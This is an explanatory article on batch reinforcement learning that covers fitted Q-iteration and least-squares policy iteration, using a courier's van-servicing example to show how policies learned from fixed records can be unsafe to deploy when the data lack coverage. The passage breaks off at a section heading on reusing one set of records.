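# Fitted Q-iteration and least-squares policy iteration: learning policies from fixed data, and why the results may be unsafe to deploy

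## What it means to learn a policy from fixed data and deploy it safely

Fitted Q-iteration and least-squares policy iteration are algorithms for batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning. They take a fixed set of recorded decisions and their results, and return a rule for making such decisions in future. Fitted Q-iteration computes the rule through a series of regressions, and least-squares policy iteration does so by solving linear equations. Neither tries out decisions while learning, which makes them useful where trials are expensive or dangerous and nobody can build a good simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. A simulator for these would have to model patients, users or students. The new rule may therefore not be tried in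 practice until somebody deploys it.

### A decision problem and its values

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one.

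A courier has one van, which is either sound or worn at the start of each quarter. The courier then either drives it for the quarter or books a service. Driving a sound van earns 12 (in hundreds of pounds) and leaves it worn with probability 0.25. A worn van breaks down often, so driving it earns only 4, and it stays worn. A service takes the whole quarter and earns nothing, but makes the van sound again. The discount factor γ is 0.8, so 10 earned next quarter counts as 8 earned now.

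A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Never book a service" is a policy. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and its true value is the return it would earn on average in the real system. The Q-function of a policy π, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is finer-grained: it gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation for that policy,

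$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\,\right],$$

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and π(s′) the action the policy takes there. (If the policy randomises, the average runs over its actions too.) In words, the value of acting now is the reward now plus the discounted value of carrying on.

If the courier never books a service, a worn van earns 4 a quarter for ever, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. Under the same policy, the value V of starting with a sound van satisfies V = 12 + 0.8 × (0.75V + 0.25 × 20), so V = 40. Booking one service for a worn van and never booking another is worth 0 + 0.8 × 40 = 32, well above the 20 from leaving it worn.

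The greedy policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest Q-value. Here it drives a sound van and services a worn one, and it is worth 50 from a sound van and 40 from a worn one. No policy does better, which a second Bellman equation confirms. This one describes the optimal values directly, and it replaces the policy's own next action with the best one:

$$Q^\star(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^\star(s',a')\,\right].$$

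| State and action | Q-value if the courier never services afterwards | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sound van, drive | 40 | 50 |
| Sound van, service | 32 | 40 |
| Worn van, drive | 20 | 36 |
| Worn van, service | 32 | 40 |

Least-squares policy iteration uses the first equation to estimate a policy's values, switches to the greedy policy, and repeats. Fitted Q-iteration tries to solve the second equation.

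### Learning from records that another policy produced

The arithmetic above used the true probabilities and rewards, which a batch learner does not have. It learns from recorded transitions, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. The policy or policies that produced the records are called the behaviour policy, and learning about any other policy from them is called off-policy learning.

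The baseline is the policy now in use, which the new one would replace. It is often the same as the behaviour policy, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) defines the baseline as the policy that collected the data. But the two can differ. Suppose the courier, who never books a service, obtains the records of a fleet whose drivers occasionally service a sound van and always drive a worn one. The fleet's habits are the behaviour policy, and the courier's own habit is the baseline. Averaging the returns in the fleet's records would estimate what the fleet earns, not what the courier earns.

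The difference between predicted value and true value matters even more. The predicted value is the return that the algorithm's Q-function assigns to the policy it outputs. The true value is the return that policy would earn in the real system. Laroche and colleagues describe plain batch learning, in the case of finitely many states, as a search for the best policy in a model estimated from the data. Because that model can be wrong, the best policy in it may not be the best in the real system.

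The fleet's records contain no service of a worn van, so the algorithm has to infer the result from the other records. Suppose it assumes that servicing any van earns nothing that quarter and leaves the van sound the next. It then recommends servicing worn vans and predicts a value of 50, against the baseline's 40. But suppose servicing a worn van actually means replacing half the engine, so the courier loses 18 that quarter instead of breaking even. The recommended policy is then worth 35, less than doing nothing, even though the algorithm's Q-function fits the recorded transitions perfectly.

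Jiang and Xie give an exact expression for this gap. Let f be the estimated Q-function, J_f(π) the predicted value of policy π and J(π) its true value. Then

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\,f(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)\,\right].$$

The term $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the right-hand side of the first Bellman equation, computed from the true rewards and probabilities but with f in place of the true Q-function. The difference in the bracket is the Bellman error. The average is over $d^\pi$, the states and actions that π visits, with earlier visits counting for more. Under the recommended policy, the courier spends one sixth of this discounted time servicing a worn van, where the Bellman error is 18, and the error is zero everywhere else. So the gap is 5 × 18/6 = 15, which is 50 minus 35. The algorithm can check the errors that contribute to this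 gap only where the old records include the states and actions the new policy visits.

### A definition of safety

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed a definition of safety fitted to this situation. The user picks a performance bound ρ₋ and a probability δ. An algorithm is safe if the probability that it returns a policy whose true value lies below ρ₋ is at most δ. With D for the data and A(D) for the policy that algorithm A returns when given them, the requirement is

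$$\Pr\left(J(A(D)) < \rho_-\right) \le \delta.$$

The definition sets two strict conditions. The algorithm may assume only that the environment is a Markov decision process, possibly a partially observable one. The guarantee must hold however the user sets the algorithm's tuning parameters.

The data in that formula are random. By chance, the fleet could have produced different records, and the algorithm would then have returned a different policy. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, a set of course slides on batch learning, lists both D and A(D) as random variables. Once the records have been collected and the algorithm has run, nothing random remains, and the returned policy has one true value, either above the bound or below it. Safety in this sense is therefore a property of the algorithm. Thomas and colleagues also call a policy safe when the data support the bound with confidence 1 −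 δ, but they add that this is a statement about "our belief concerning that policy given the observed data" and not about the policy itself.

A courier who receives a new policy cannot read δ as the chance that this policy is below the bound. Suppose a thousand couriers, each with a separate set of fleet records of the same length, run the same safe algorithm with δ at 0.05. On average, no more than 50 of them will receive a policy below the bound. But that count is out of all thousand, including those to whom the algorithm returned no new policy because there was too little evidence. If only 100 couriers received a new policy, 50 of those policies could be below the bound and the algorithm would still satisfy the definition.

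A safe algorithm may also be useless, since one that never proposes a change is perfectly safe. For this reason, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both the mistake rate, which is the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and the probability of returning one that is strictly better.

The natural choice for ρ₋ is the baseline's own value, and much of the later literature makes this choice under the name of safe policy improvement. In the form that *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses, the new policy's value must, with probability above 1 − δ, be at least the behaviour policy's value minus an admissible loss ζ. A policy can therefore meet the condition and still be worse than the behaviour policy. With ζ at 5, the courier's engine-replacing policy would pass with a value of 35, compared with the behaviour policy's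 40.

### Other meanings of the word

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term", and *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) shows how many meanings it has. About half of the survey's scheme concerns the harm a learner can do while exploring. A batch learner does not explore, so the concern becomes harm at deployment. The other half of the scheme changes what the learner optimises, and there are real differences there from the 2015 definition.

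One family of methods ranks policies by their worst outcome instead of their average. García and Fernández repeat an example from Heger (1994) with two policies whose expected returns are 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. The first earns 44 + 2γ in its worst case, while the second earns 310 + 2γ every time. An algorithm that is safe in the 2015 sense, with its bound set at the second policy's value, may return the first policy and still satisfy its guarantee. Other methods penalise the variance of the return, which narrows the spread of outcomes but counts unusually high returns against a policy as much as unusually low ones.

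Another family adds constraints, so that the policy must maximise the return while keeping some other expected quantity, such as cost or the number of accidents, within a limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), this has become the prevalent formalism in the field. García and Fernández also list a "chance constraint", close to the 2015 definition, which requires an expected return above a threshold with a chosen probability.

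Safety can also have its plainest meaning, which is keeping out of dangerous states. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate guarantee from performance. They provide it with a shield, which removes any action whose worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state, judged from the data, is too high. Safe policy improvement assumes that the baseline is safe and guarantees only that the return will not fall much. If the baseline sometimes enters dangerous states, a policy that enters them more often but earns enough elsewhere to raise the return still counts as an improvement.

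A policy that is better on average can still be worse for some people. Suppose a new dosing rule improves the outcome by 2 points for nine patients in ten and worsens it by 8 points for the tenth. The average gain is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 point, so an algorithm that is safe in the 2015 sense may return this rule, and would be correct to do so by that definition. A policy's true value is an average over everyone who enters the system, so gains for a large enough majority can outweigh serious harm to a minority.

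In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues pointed out in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* that earlier guarantees, including the 2015 one, cover only one kind of undesirable behaviour, a fall in the main objective. Their framework lets the user define a different measure g of what must not happen and requires Pr(g(A(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. They tested it on insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward already penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm did so in none of 200 trials. In their other example, which used records of 43,303 Brazilian students, three standard prediction methods overestimated men's future grades and underestimated women's, errors that can cancel out in an average over all students.

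A user could set g to the harm done to that tenth patient's group, but someone would have to specify the group first. The algorithm would then return no new policy until it had enough records of that group to bound the harm, which would take longer for a smaller group. That behaviour seems right, though inconvenient.

### From a high predicted value to a decision

Suppose someone wants to deploy a new policy because its predicted value is 50 and the baseline earns 40. For these numbers to justify switching, even on average, four further conditions must hold, at least closely enough that the errors add up to less than the gap of 10.

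1. The class of functions that the algorithm fits can hold the values it is looking for.
2. The data cover the states and actions that the new policy would visit.
3. The choice of this policy over the others has not inflated its estimate.
4. The records describe the system that the policy will face, including what its owner wants from it.

The engine-replacing policy fails because of coverage alone. Inflation by choice is easier to overlook because it can occur even when every estimate is unbiased. In the simplest case, given by Thomas and colleagues, a test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability δ. If a search runs that test on two policies and accepts either one that passes, the chance of a mistake can reach 2δ. Both learning algorithms choose among far more than two policies. Even the 2015 guarantee depends on the last premise, and Thomas and colleagues warn that their probabilities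 are only approximate if the process behind the data changes over time.

None of the four can be determined from the predicted value. In one of the courier's two worlds, servicing a worn van costs nothing beyond the lost quarter, and in the other it costs 18. The fleet's records are identical in both, so the algorithm does the same calculations and predicts a value of 50 either way. Yet the courier gains 10 by switching in one world and loses 5 in the other. Running the regression for longer or fitting it more closely cannot show which world the courier is in.

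One can check a classifier by running it on examples kept back from training and counting its mistakes. By the bound that Jiang and Xie quote, with 10,000 such examples the observed error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence, however the classifier was produced. This check does not carry over directly to a policy. Transitions kept back from the fleet's records would confirm that the Q-function predicts the fleet's quarters well, but they would include no case of a worn van being serviced, so they could not test the Q-function's predictions for that case.

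The courier needs a separate estimate of the new policy's true value, with an error margin, from records not used to choose the policy. The test must allow for the conclusion that there is not enough evidence, which would be the correct conclusion from the fleet's data. The courier could then pay to service one worn van and see how much it costs.

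## How fitted Q-iteration works

Fitted Q-iteration tries to find the optimal Q-function, which satisfies the Bellman equation with the maximum in it. A courier who knew the true rewards and probabilities could find this function by value iteration. Value iteration starts with a Q-function that is zero everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, uses the result as the next Q-function, and repeats. After one round, the Q-function gives the expected reward of a single action. After N rounds, it is $Q_N$, which gives the best expected discounted reward over N actions. As N grows, $Q_N$ approaches the optimal Q-function.

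A batch learner cannot compute that right-hand side because it does not have the probabilities. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) replaced the computation in each round with a regression on the recorded transitions and named the result fitted Q-iteration.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm needs a set of transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$ and a regression method, which can be any method that learns to predict a number from examples.

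1. Set $\hat Q_0(s,a) = 0$ for every state and action, and start with N = 1.
2. For each transition, compute the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q_{N-1}(s'_i, a')$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $y_i$ from $(s_i, a_i)$. The fitted function is $\hat Q_N$.
4. Raise N by one and repeat lines 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.
5. Return the greedy policy for the last $\hat Q_N$.

The regression uses the same inputs in every round, and only the targets change. In the first round, the targets are the rewards. From the second round on, each target also includes the previous round's estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. A transition that ends the process has no next state, so its target is the reward alone, and the records must show which transitions these are.

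The maximum in line 2 lets the algorithm learn about policies other than the one that produced the records, because the target uses the action with the highest current estimated value in the next state, whatever the behaviour policy did there. But the records may not include that action in that state, and then its estimated value depends on how the regression generalises from other records. Suppose the courier fits one regression tree for driving and another for servicing. A regression tree splits its examples into groups and predicts the average target of each group. The fleet serviced only sound vans, so the servicing tree cannot split vans by condition and predicts the same value for all of them, which is why the algorithm recommends servicing worn vans.

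Finding the maximum Q-value is easy with two or three actions. It can be difficult when the action is a continuous quantity, and in one experiment Ernst and colleagues compared only nine evenly spaced values. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) covers a harder case, where each action is a whole function. In every round, its algorithm fits a policy by maximizing the average Q-value over the recorded next states, minus a penalty for complexity. It then uses the Q-value of that policy's action in place of the maximum.

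### Four transitions by hand

A small example has two states, A and B, two actions, "go" and "stay", and a discount factor of 0.9. The data contain four records, one for each pair of state and action. Going from A earns 0 and leads to B, while staying in A earns 0.5. Going from B earns 10 and ends the process, while staying in B earns 0. A table with one entry for each pair fits the targets exactly, so the regression adds no error.

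| State and action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0.95 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| B, go | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B, stay | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

After one round, the greedy choice at A is to stay, because staying earns 0.5 immediately while going earns 0, and the reward of 10 is two actions away. In the second round, the target for going from A becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the greedy choice switches to "go". In the third, the target for staying in A rises to 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, since one can stay once and go afterwards. The values don't change in later rounds.

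At A, the values of the two actions end up only 0.4 apart, because a wrong choice causes only a one-step delay. An error of 5 per cent in either value could reverse the decision. The values also depend heavily on the end marks. If the record of going from B lacked its end mark and listed B as the next state, the value of that action would climb towards 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

### Why regression averages out chance

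In that example each action always has the same result, but a sound van that is driven may stay sound or become worn. Suppose the fleet's records contain four quarters in which a sound van was driven, and in one of them it ended up worn. If the current estimates are 50 for a sound van and 40 for a worn one, three of the targets are 12 + 0.8 × 50 = 52 and the other is 12 + 0.8 × 40 = 44. The state and action are the same in all four records, so the regression must give all four the same prediction. The prediction with the smallest sum of squared errors is their average, 50, which is what value iteration would have computed from the true probabilities.

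In general, the function that minimises the expected squared error gives the average target for each state and action. The average of the targets in line 2 is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation evaluated with $\hat Q_{N-1}$, so fitted Q-iteration can approximate value iteration without estimating any probabilities.

The averaging works only if the regression pools enough records. In a problem where a point moves left or right with a lot of random noise, Ernst and colleagues grew their trees until each one reproduced its examples exactly. The resulting Q-function was jagged because it fit the noise. Pruning the trees, which leaves more records in each group, removed the jaggedness.

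Pooling cannot correct an unlucky set of records. In four quarters of driving a sound van, the chance that the van never becomes worn is nearly one in three. The algorithm would then value driving at 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 instead of 50, and further rounds would not help because each one uses the same four records. Some versions avoid this by drawing new transitions in every round. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one that draws them from a simulator, and *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) studies one that collects a fresh batch from the system each time. Neither is possible with only a fixed set of records.

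### When to stop

Each round extends the horizon by one action, and discounting makes distant actions matter less. So the number of rounds can be fixed in advance. Let $\pi_N$ be the greedy policy for the exact $Q_N$, and let B be the largest reward in absolute size. Ernst and colleagues give the bound

$$\max_s \left| V^{\pi_N}(s) - V^\star(s) \right| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\gamma^N B}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

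where $V^{\pi_N}(s)$ is the value of following $\pi_N$ from state s and $V^\star(s)$ is the best possible value. For the four transitions, where B is 10 and γ is 0.9, it takes 73 rounds to bring the right-hand side below 1. The greedy policy was in fact optimal after two.

The bound applies to the exact $Q_N$, not the fitted $\hat Q_N$, so it covers only the loss from stopping early. Using it to choose N assumes that the regressions were accurate. Another option is to stop when two successive Q-functions hardly differ, but with some regression methods that never happens.

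### Which regressions settle

Ernst and colleagues built on two earlier methods. Gordon (1995) analysed the first, fitted value iteration, in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*. Like fitted Q-iteration, it fits a function in each round, but it assumes that the user knows the rewards and probabilities. Ormoneit and Sen (2002), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked from recorded transitions instead. They used kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the recorded targets, giving nearby records more weight. Ernst and colleagues allowed any regression method, partly because nobody can know in advance what shape the successive Q-functions will take.

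Both earlier methods come with a proof of convergence. It assumes that every prediction is a weighted average of the targets, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and stay the same from round to round. If two Q-functions differ by at most d anywhere, their maxima over actions also differ by at most d, so the targets computed from them differ by at most γd. Averaging cannot enlarge a difference, so the next two Q-functions also differ by at most γd. The gap shrinks by at least this factor each round, so the sequence converges to the same Q-function wherever it starts.

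That Q-function need not be the right one. Gordon observed that an approximate algorithm for one environment is an exact algorithm for a different one. With averaging weights, the prediction for a state and action is the value one would expect if that action led at random to one of the recorded results, with the weights as probabilities. The algorithm finds the best policy for this made-up system. In the courier's made-up system, servicing a worn van costs nothing, and the calculation still converges. Ormoneit and Sen proved that their policy approaches the optimal one as the data grow without limit, but they also found that every method they considered for estimating values has a bias, typically larger than in a comparable regression problem.

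Several common methods have fixed weights, including averaging over the k nearest neighbours and trees that choose their splits without using the targets. The more accurate tree methods do use the targets, so their groups change from round to round and the sequence may never converge. It still stays bounded, because the average of a group of targets cannot exceed the largest target. If no reward exceeds B in size, no value can exceed B + γB + γ²B + …, which is B/(1 − γ).

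Linear regression can fail on both counts. Its predictions also use fixed weights, because its coefficients are $(\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\mathsf T}y$, where Φ holds the features of the recorded states and actions and only the targets y change. But some of the weights can be negative. For example, a straight line through targets $y_1$ at position 1 and $y_2$ at position 2 predicts $2y_2 - y_1$ at position 3. If both targets are off by d in opposite directions, that prediction is off by 3d, or 2.7d after discounting at 0.9. When the next round's targets depend on that prediction, errors can grow each round and the values may diverge to infinity. Clipping each fitted value to the possible range, as the algorithm for functional actions does, keeps the values bounded but does not make the sequence converge.

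### Car on the Hill

The most thorough test in the 2005 paper is a simulated car that must get from a valley to the top of a hill as fast as possible. The state is the car's position and speed, and the two actions are full acceleration and full deceleration. The reward is 1 for reaching the top at a permitted speed, −1 for leaving the track on the other side or going too fast, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.95.

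Ernst and colleagues collected data by running 1,000 episodes from rest at the bottom of the valley, choosing each action at random. This gave 58,090 transitions, only 18 of which reached the goal. They ran 50 rounds with each regression method and then used the simulator to measure the greedy policy's true value, averaged over a grid of 289 starting states. Even the optimal policy averages only 0.36, partly because the car cannot avoid a penalty when it starts from some of those states.

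| Regression method | 100 episodes | 300 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree bagging | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Extra-Trees | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Pruned CART (a single tree) | −0.26 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Totally randomised trees | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Kd-tree (a single tree) | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Tree bagging, which averages 50 trees each grown on a random resample of the records, scored 0.30. Its policy was optimal from the bottom of the valley, where all the recorded episodes began, even though the records came from random driving and contained only 18 successes. The algorithm can learn such a policy because line 2 joins transitions from different episodes, so no single episode has to show a good route. The Q-function was least accurate where there were few records, such as at the far left of the track at high speed.

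With 100 episodes, only two transitions reached the goal, and the regression method determined whether the policy was useful or harmful. Each tree in tree bagging leaves out about a third of the records, so many trees were grown without at least one of the two successes. Extra-Trees, which chooses the best of a few random splits at each step, grows every tree on all the records and still scored 0.12. Pruned CART scored −0.26. A user without a simulator could not have produced this table to choose a method. The scores for nearest neighbours and the kd-tree are also biased upward, because Ernst and colleagues tried several settings of each and reported the one with the best true value.

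They also tried linear regression on grids laid over the position and speed, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells. With a piecewise-linear function on the grid, the best size, 14 × 14, scored 0.25. With the same problem and records, the Q-values diverged to infinity on a 12 × 12 grid and on other grids close in size to ones where they didn't diverge. Divergence is easier to notice than a policy that scores −0.26 with ordinary Q-values.

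Neither stopping rule would have helped much here. After 50 rounds the bound allows a loss of about 62, in a problem where every return lies between −1 and 1. The change between successive Q-functions shrank at first, began to grow again from the fifth round, and peaked at the nineteenth. Most of the records lie near the bottom of the valley, and the value of the goal takes many rounds to spread back to them. A user who stopped just before the change began to grow again would have had a Q-function still close to zero where the car starts.

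In the same work, Ernst and colleagues compared fitted Q-iteration with Q-learning, which adjusts its estimate after each transition and then discards the record. On piecewise-constant grids, fitted Q-iteration's best score was 0.21 and Q-learning's was 0.04, both from the same 1,000 episodes. The comparison is a little unfair to Q-learning, which used each transition only once. They point out that Q-learning would reach the same Q-function as fitted Q-iteration on such a grid if it passed through the records endlessly and its adjustments shrank at a suitable rate.

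In a harder problem, a simulated bicycle had to stay upright and ride to a goal a kilometre away. The policy was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions. After 230 rounds, it reached the goal in all 90 test rides. After 240 rounds, it reached the goal in 62, even though its average return had gone up. Such drops became rarer with more data, but few users would expect the number of rounds to matter so much.

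### From trees to neural networks

In *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, Riedmiller (2005) used a neural network as the regression method. Earlier work trained networks on Q-values by adjusting the weights after every new transition. Riedmiller found this slow and unreliable, often taking tens of thousands of episodes, because a weight change that improves the estimate in one state can make it worse in others. Fitting the network to all the stored transitions together preserves the old estimates while the network learns new ones.

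His network had only two hidden layers of five units each. He tested it on balancing a pole, using records of random actions in which the pole fell after about six steps. He repeated the experiment 50 times for each amount of data, with new records and new starting weights every time. With 200 episodes, all 50 runs produced a policy that kept the pole up for the full 300 seconds in every test. With 50 episodes, 23 runs did. So two users who ran the same algorithm on 50 episodes each could easily have got one policy that passed every test and one that didn't.

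The output of Riedmiller's network always lies between 0 and 1, so its value estimates can't diverge to infinity, but they can still be wrong. In his mountain-car experiment, the learner also gathered its own data by running an episode with the current greedy policy before each round. All 20 runs succeeded, after about 2,800 steps on average. This is no longer batch learning, because when the learner overestimates an action, it soon tries that action and records the result.

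Researchers soon applied the method outside simulation. Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, used it to steer a car, learning from data collected on that car without a model or simulation. The project page *data efficient rl* lists a 2010 version that controlled a toy racing car from raw camera pixels. Riedmiller also co-wrote *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which presented the deep Q-network, a method that learned seven Atari games from screen pixels.

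A deep Q-network acts in its environment while it learns, and it makes small adjustments to its weights instead of completing a regression in each round, but its regression target has the same form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, writes the target as $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$, where θ⁻ stands for earlier or slowly updated weights. The network with these weights takes the place of $\hat Q_{N-1}$. If θ⁻ stays fixed for long enough, the training between its updates amounts to one round of fitted Q-iteration.

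### Replacing the squared loss

For most of this history the regression minimised squared error. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with the log-loss that people use to train classifiers. They scale all values to lie between 0 and 1, and for a target y and a prediction q the loss is

$$\ell(q, y) = y \log\frac{1}{q} + (1-y)\log\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

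The average target also minimises log-loss, so chance still averages out, and a table with a free entry for every state and action would give the same Q-function as before. The two losses give different results when the regression cannot fit everything and has to trade an error in one place against an error in another. A prediction that is 0.1 too high adds the same squared loss everywhere, but it adds about five times as much log-loss when the true average is 0 as when it is 0.5. The larger penalty near 0 makes sense because targets that must lie between 0 and 1 and average close to 0 cannot vary much, so they are more reliable than targets in the middle of the range.

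Ayoub and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards, and proved that the gain from log-loss depends on how low the optimal policy's cost is. With squared loss, the standard bound on the learned policy's excess cost shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of transitions. With log-loss, the main term shrinks like $\sqrt{v^\star/n}$, where $v^\star$ is the cost of the optimal policy. If the optimal policy always reaches its goal at no cost, that term is zero and the rest of the bound shrinks like $1/n$. A hundred times as much data then cuts the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. In their experiments, log-loss also needed fewer samples on problems where the optimal policy reliably reaches the goal. The proof still assumes that the data cover everything any policy might visit, so it does not apply to the courier.

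Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the advantage differently. The reward lost by acting greedily on a wrong Q-function depends on the average size of its errors, and squaring gives rare large errors too much influence. If the values are off by 0.5 in one state in a hundred and exact elsewhere, the mean absolute error is 0.005, but the root mean squared error is 0.05. Minimising absolute error directly would fit the median instead of the mean. If an action gives a reward of 10 four times in ten and 0 otherwise, its median is 0 and its mean is 4, so a greedy policy based on medians would choose a certain reward of 1 over it. Log-loss still fits the mean, and it controls the absolute error better than squared loss does. It also did better than squared loss in their test with a linear Q-function, though they tested only an inverted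 pendulum. Earlier work had suggested that the choice of loss hardly matters with linear functions, and one test problem is not enough to settle the question. For large neural networks, *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested the related idea of training the value function to classify values into histogram bins, using Atari games, chess and robot manipulation.

### The method in current use

The 2005 recipe is still used with little change. *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes it in an analysis of how to learn heuristics for combinatorial problems. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies it to records of children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. For each treatment decision, it fits a separate model for each of three possible actions, using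 only records in which clinicians took that action.

The ECMO models are boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Because they add corrections instead of averaging targets, the bound of B/(1 − γ) does not strictly apply to them, but the algorithm stops after ten rounds, so the values have little chance to diverge. The algorithm starts from a fit to the rewards alone, so the final Q-function covers eleven decisions, and any later benefit or harm has no effect on the recommendation. With the car, Ernst and colleagues could measure the effect of such choices by running each policy from 289 starting states, but a hospital has no comparable way to test ten rounds against twenty.

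## How least-squares policy iteration works

Least-squares policy iteration is an approximate form of policy iteration, which Howard published in 1960 for problems where one knows the rewards and probabilities.

### Exact policy iteration

Each round has two steps. Policy evaluation finds the Q-function of the current policy by solving its Bellman equation, a linear system with one equation for each state-action pair. Policy improvement then switches to the greedy policy for that Q-function. The algorithm stops when the greedy policy no longer changes.

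If a courier's initial policy is never to book a service, the algorithm evaluates that policy once and switches to driving sound vans and servicing worn ones. Evaluating this second policy leaves the greedy choices unchanged, so the algorithm stops after two evaluations with the optimal policy.

Each new greedy policy π′ is at least as good as the old policy π from every state. In each state, π′ picks the action with the highest value under π, so taking that action once and then returning to π is worth at least as much as following π throughout. The same is true in the next state, so following π′ for two actions before returning to π is worth at least as much as following it for one. This reasoning extends to any number of actions, and so to following π′ forever. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the improvements must end, and they end only when no action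 in any state has a higher value than the one the policy picks. According to *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), the improvements often end very quickly in practice.

### The evaluation step

In *Model-Free Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2001), Lagoudakis and Parr replaced the exact evaluation with an estimate from recorded transitions. They gave a full account in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2003). They started from least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), which Bradtke and Barto published in 1996 for estimating the value of each state under a fixed policy. Choosing an action from state values requires knowing where each action leads, so Lagoudakis and Parr wrote a version that estimates Q-values, called LSTDQ.

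LSTDQ writes the Q-function as a weighted sum of features,

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{\mathsf T} w,$$

where φ(s,a) is a list of k numbers describing the state and action, and w is a list of k weights. The features can be curved functions of the state, such as the square of a speed. Only the weights have to enter linearly.

The equations for w follow from the regressions of fitted Q-iteration, with one change. To evaluate a policy π, the target for each record uses the action that π would take in the next state instead of the best action there. Write $\phi_i$ for $\phi(s_i,a_i)$ and $\phi'_i$ for $\phi(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))$. With current weights w, the target is $r_i + \gamma \phi_i'^{\mathsf T} w$. A least-squares fit to these targets gives new weights w′ that satisfy

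$$\sum_i \phi_i \left( r_i + \gamma\, \phi_i'^{\mathsf T} w - \phi_i^{\mathsf T} w' \right) = 0.$$

Computing the targets applies the Bellman equation, and the result may be a function that the features cannot express. The regression then projects it back to the closest function that they can. One could repeat this round after round, but LSTDQ looks for weights that another round would leave unchanged, called the projected fixed point. Setting w′ equal to w and collecting terms gives

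$$A w = b, \qquad A = \sum_i \phi_i\,(\phi_i - \gamma \phi'_i)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad b = \sum_i \phi_i\, r_i.$$

This is a system of k equations in k unknowns, which a computer solves once. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that repeated regression and LSTD solve the same system, the first by iteration and the second directly. Iteration can fail where the direct method succeeds. Suppose there is one feature, and each round of regression changes its weight from w to 1.8w + 4. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 4, 11.2, 24.2 and on without limit, while solving w = 1.8w + 4 directly gives −5. That solution may still be far from the right value.

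With k features, the matrix A has k² entries, regardless of the number of records. Adding each record takes about k² operations, and solving the system takes about k³. With 100 features, A has 10,000 entries, which are easy for a computer to store, but with a million features it would have a trillion. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) gives this quadratic complexity as the drawback of LSTD, which is otherwise stable. The system also has no unique solution if, for example, some feature is zero in every record. Lagoudakis and Parr suggest adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to A in such cases.

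### One set of records for every policy

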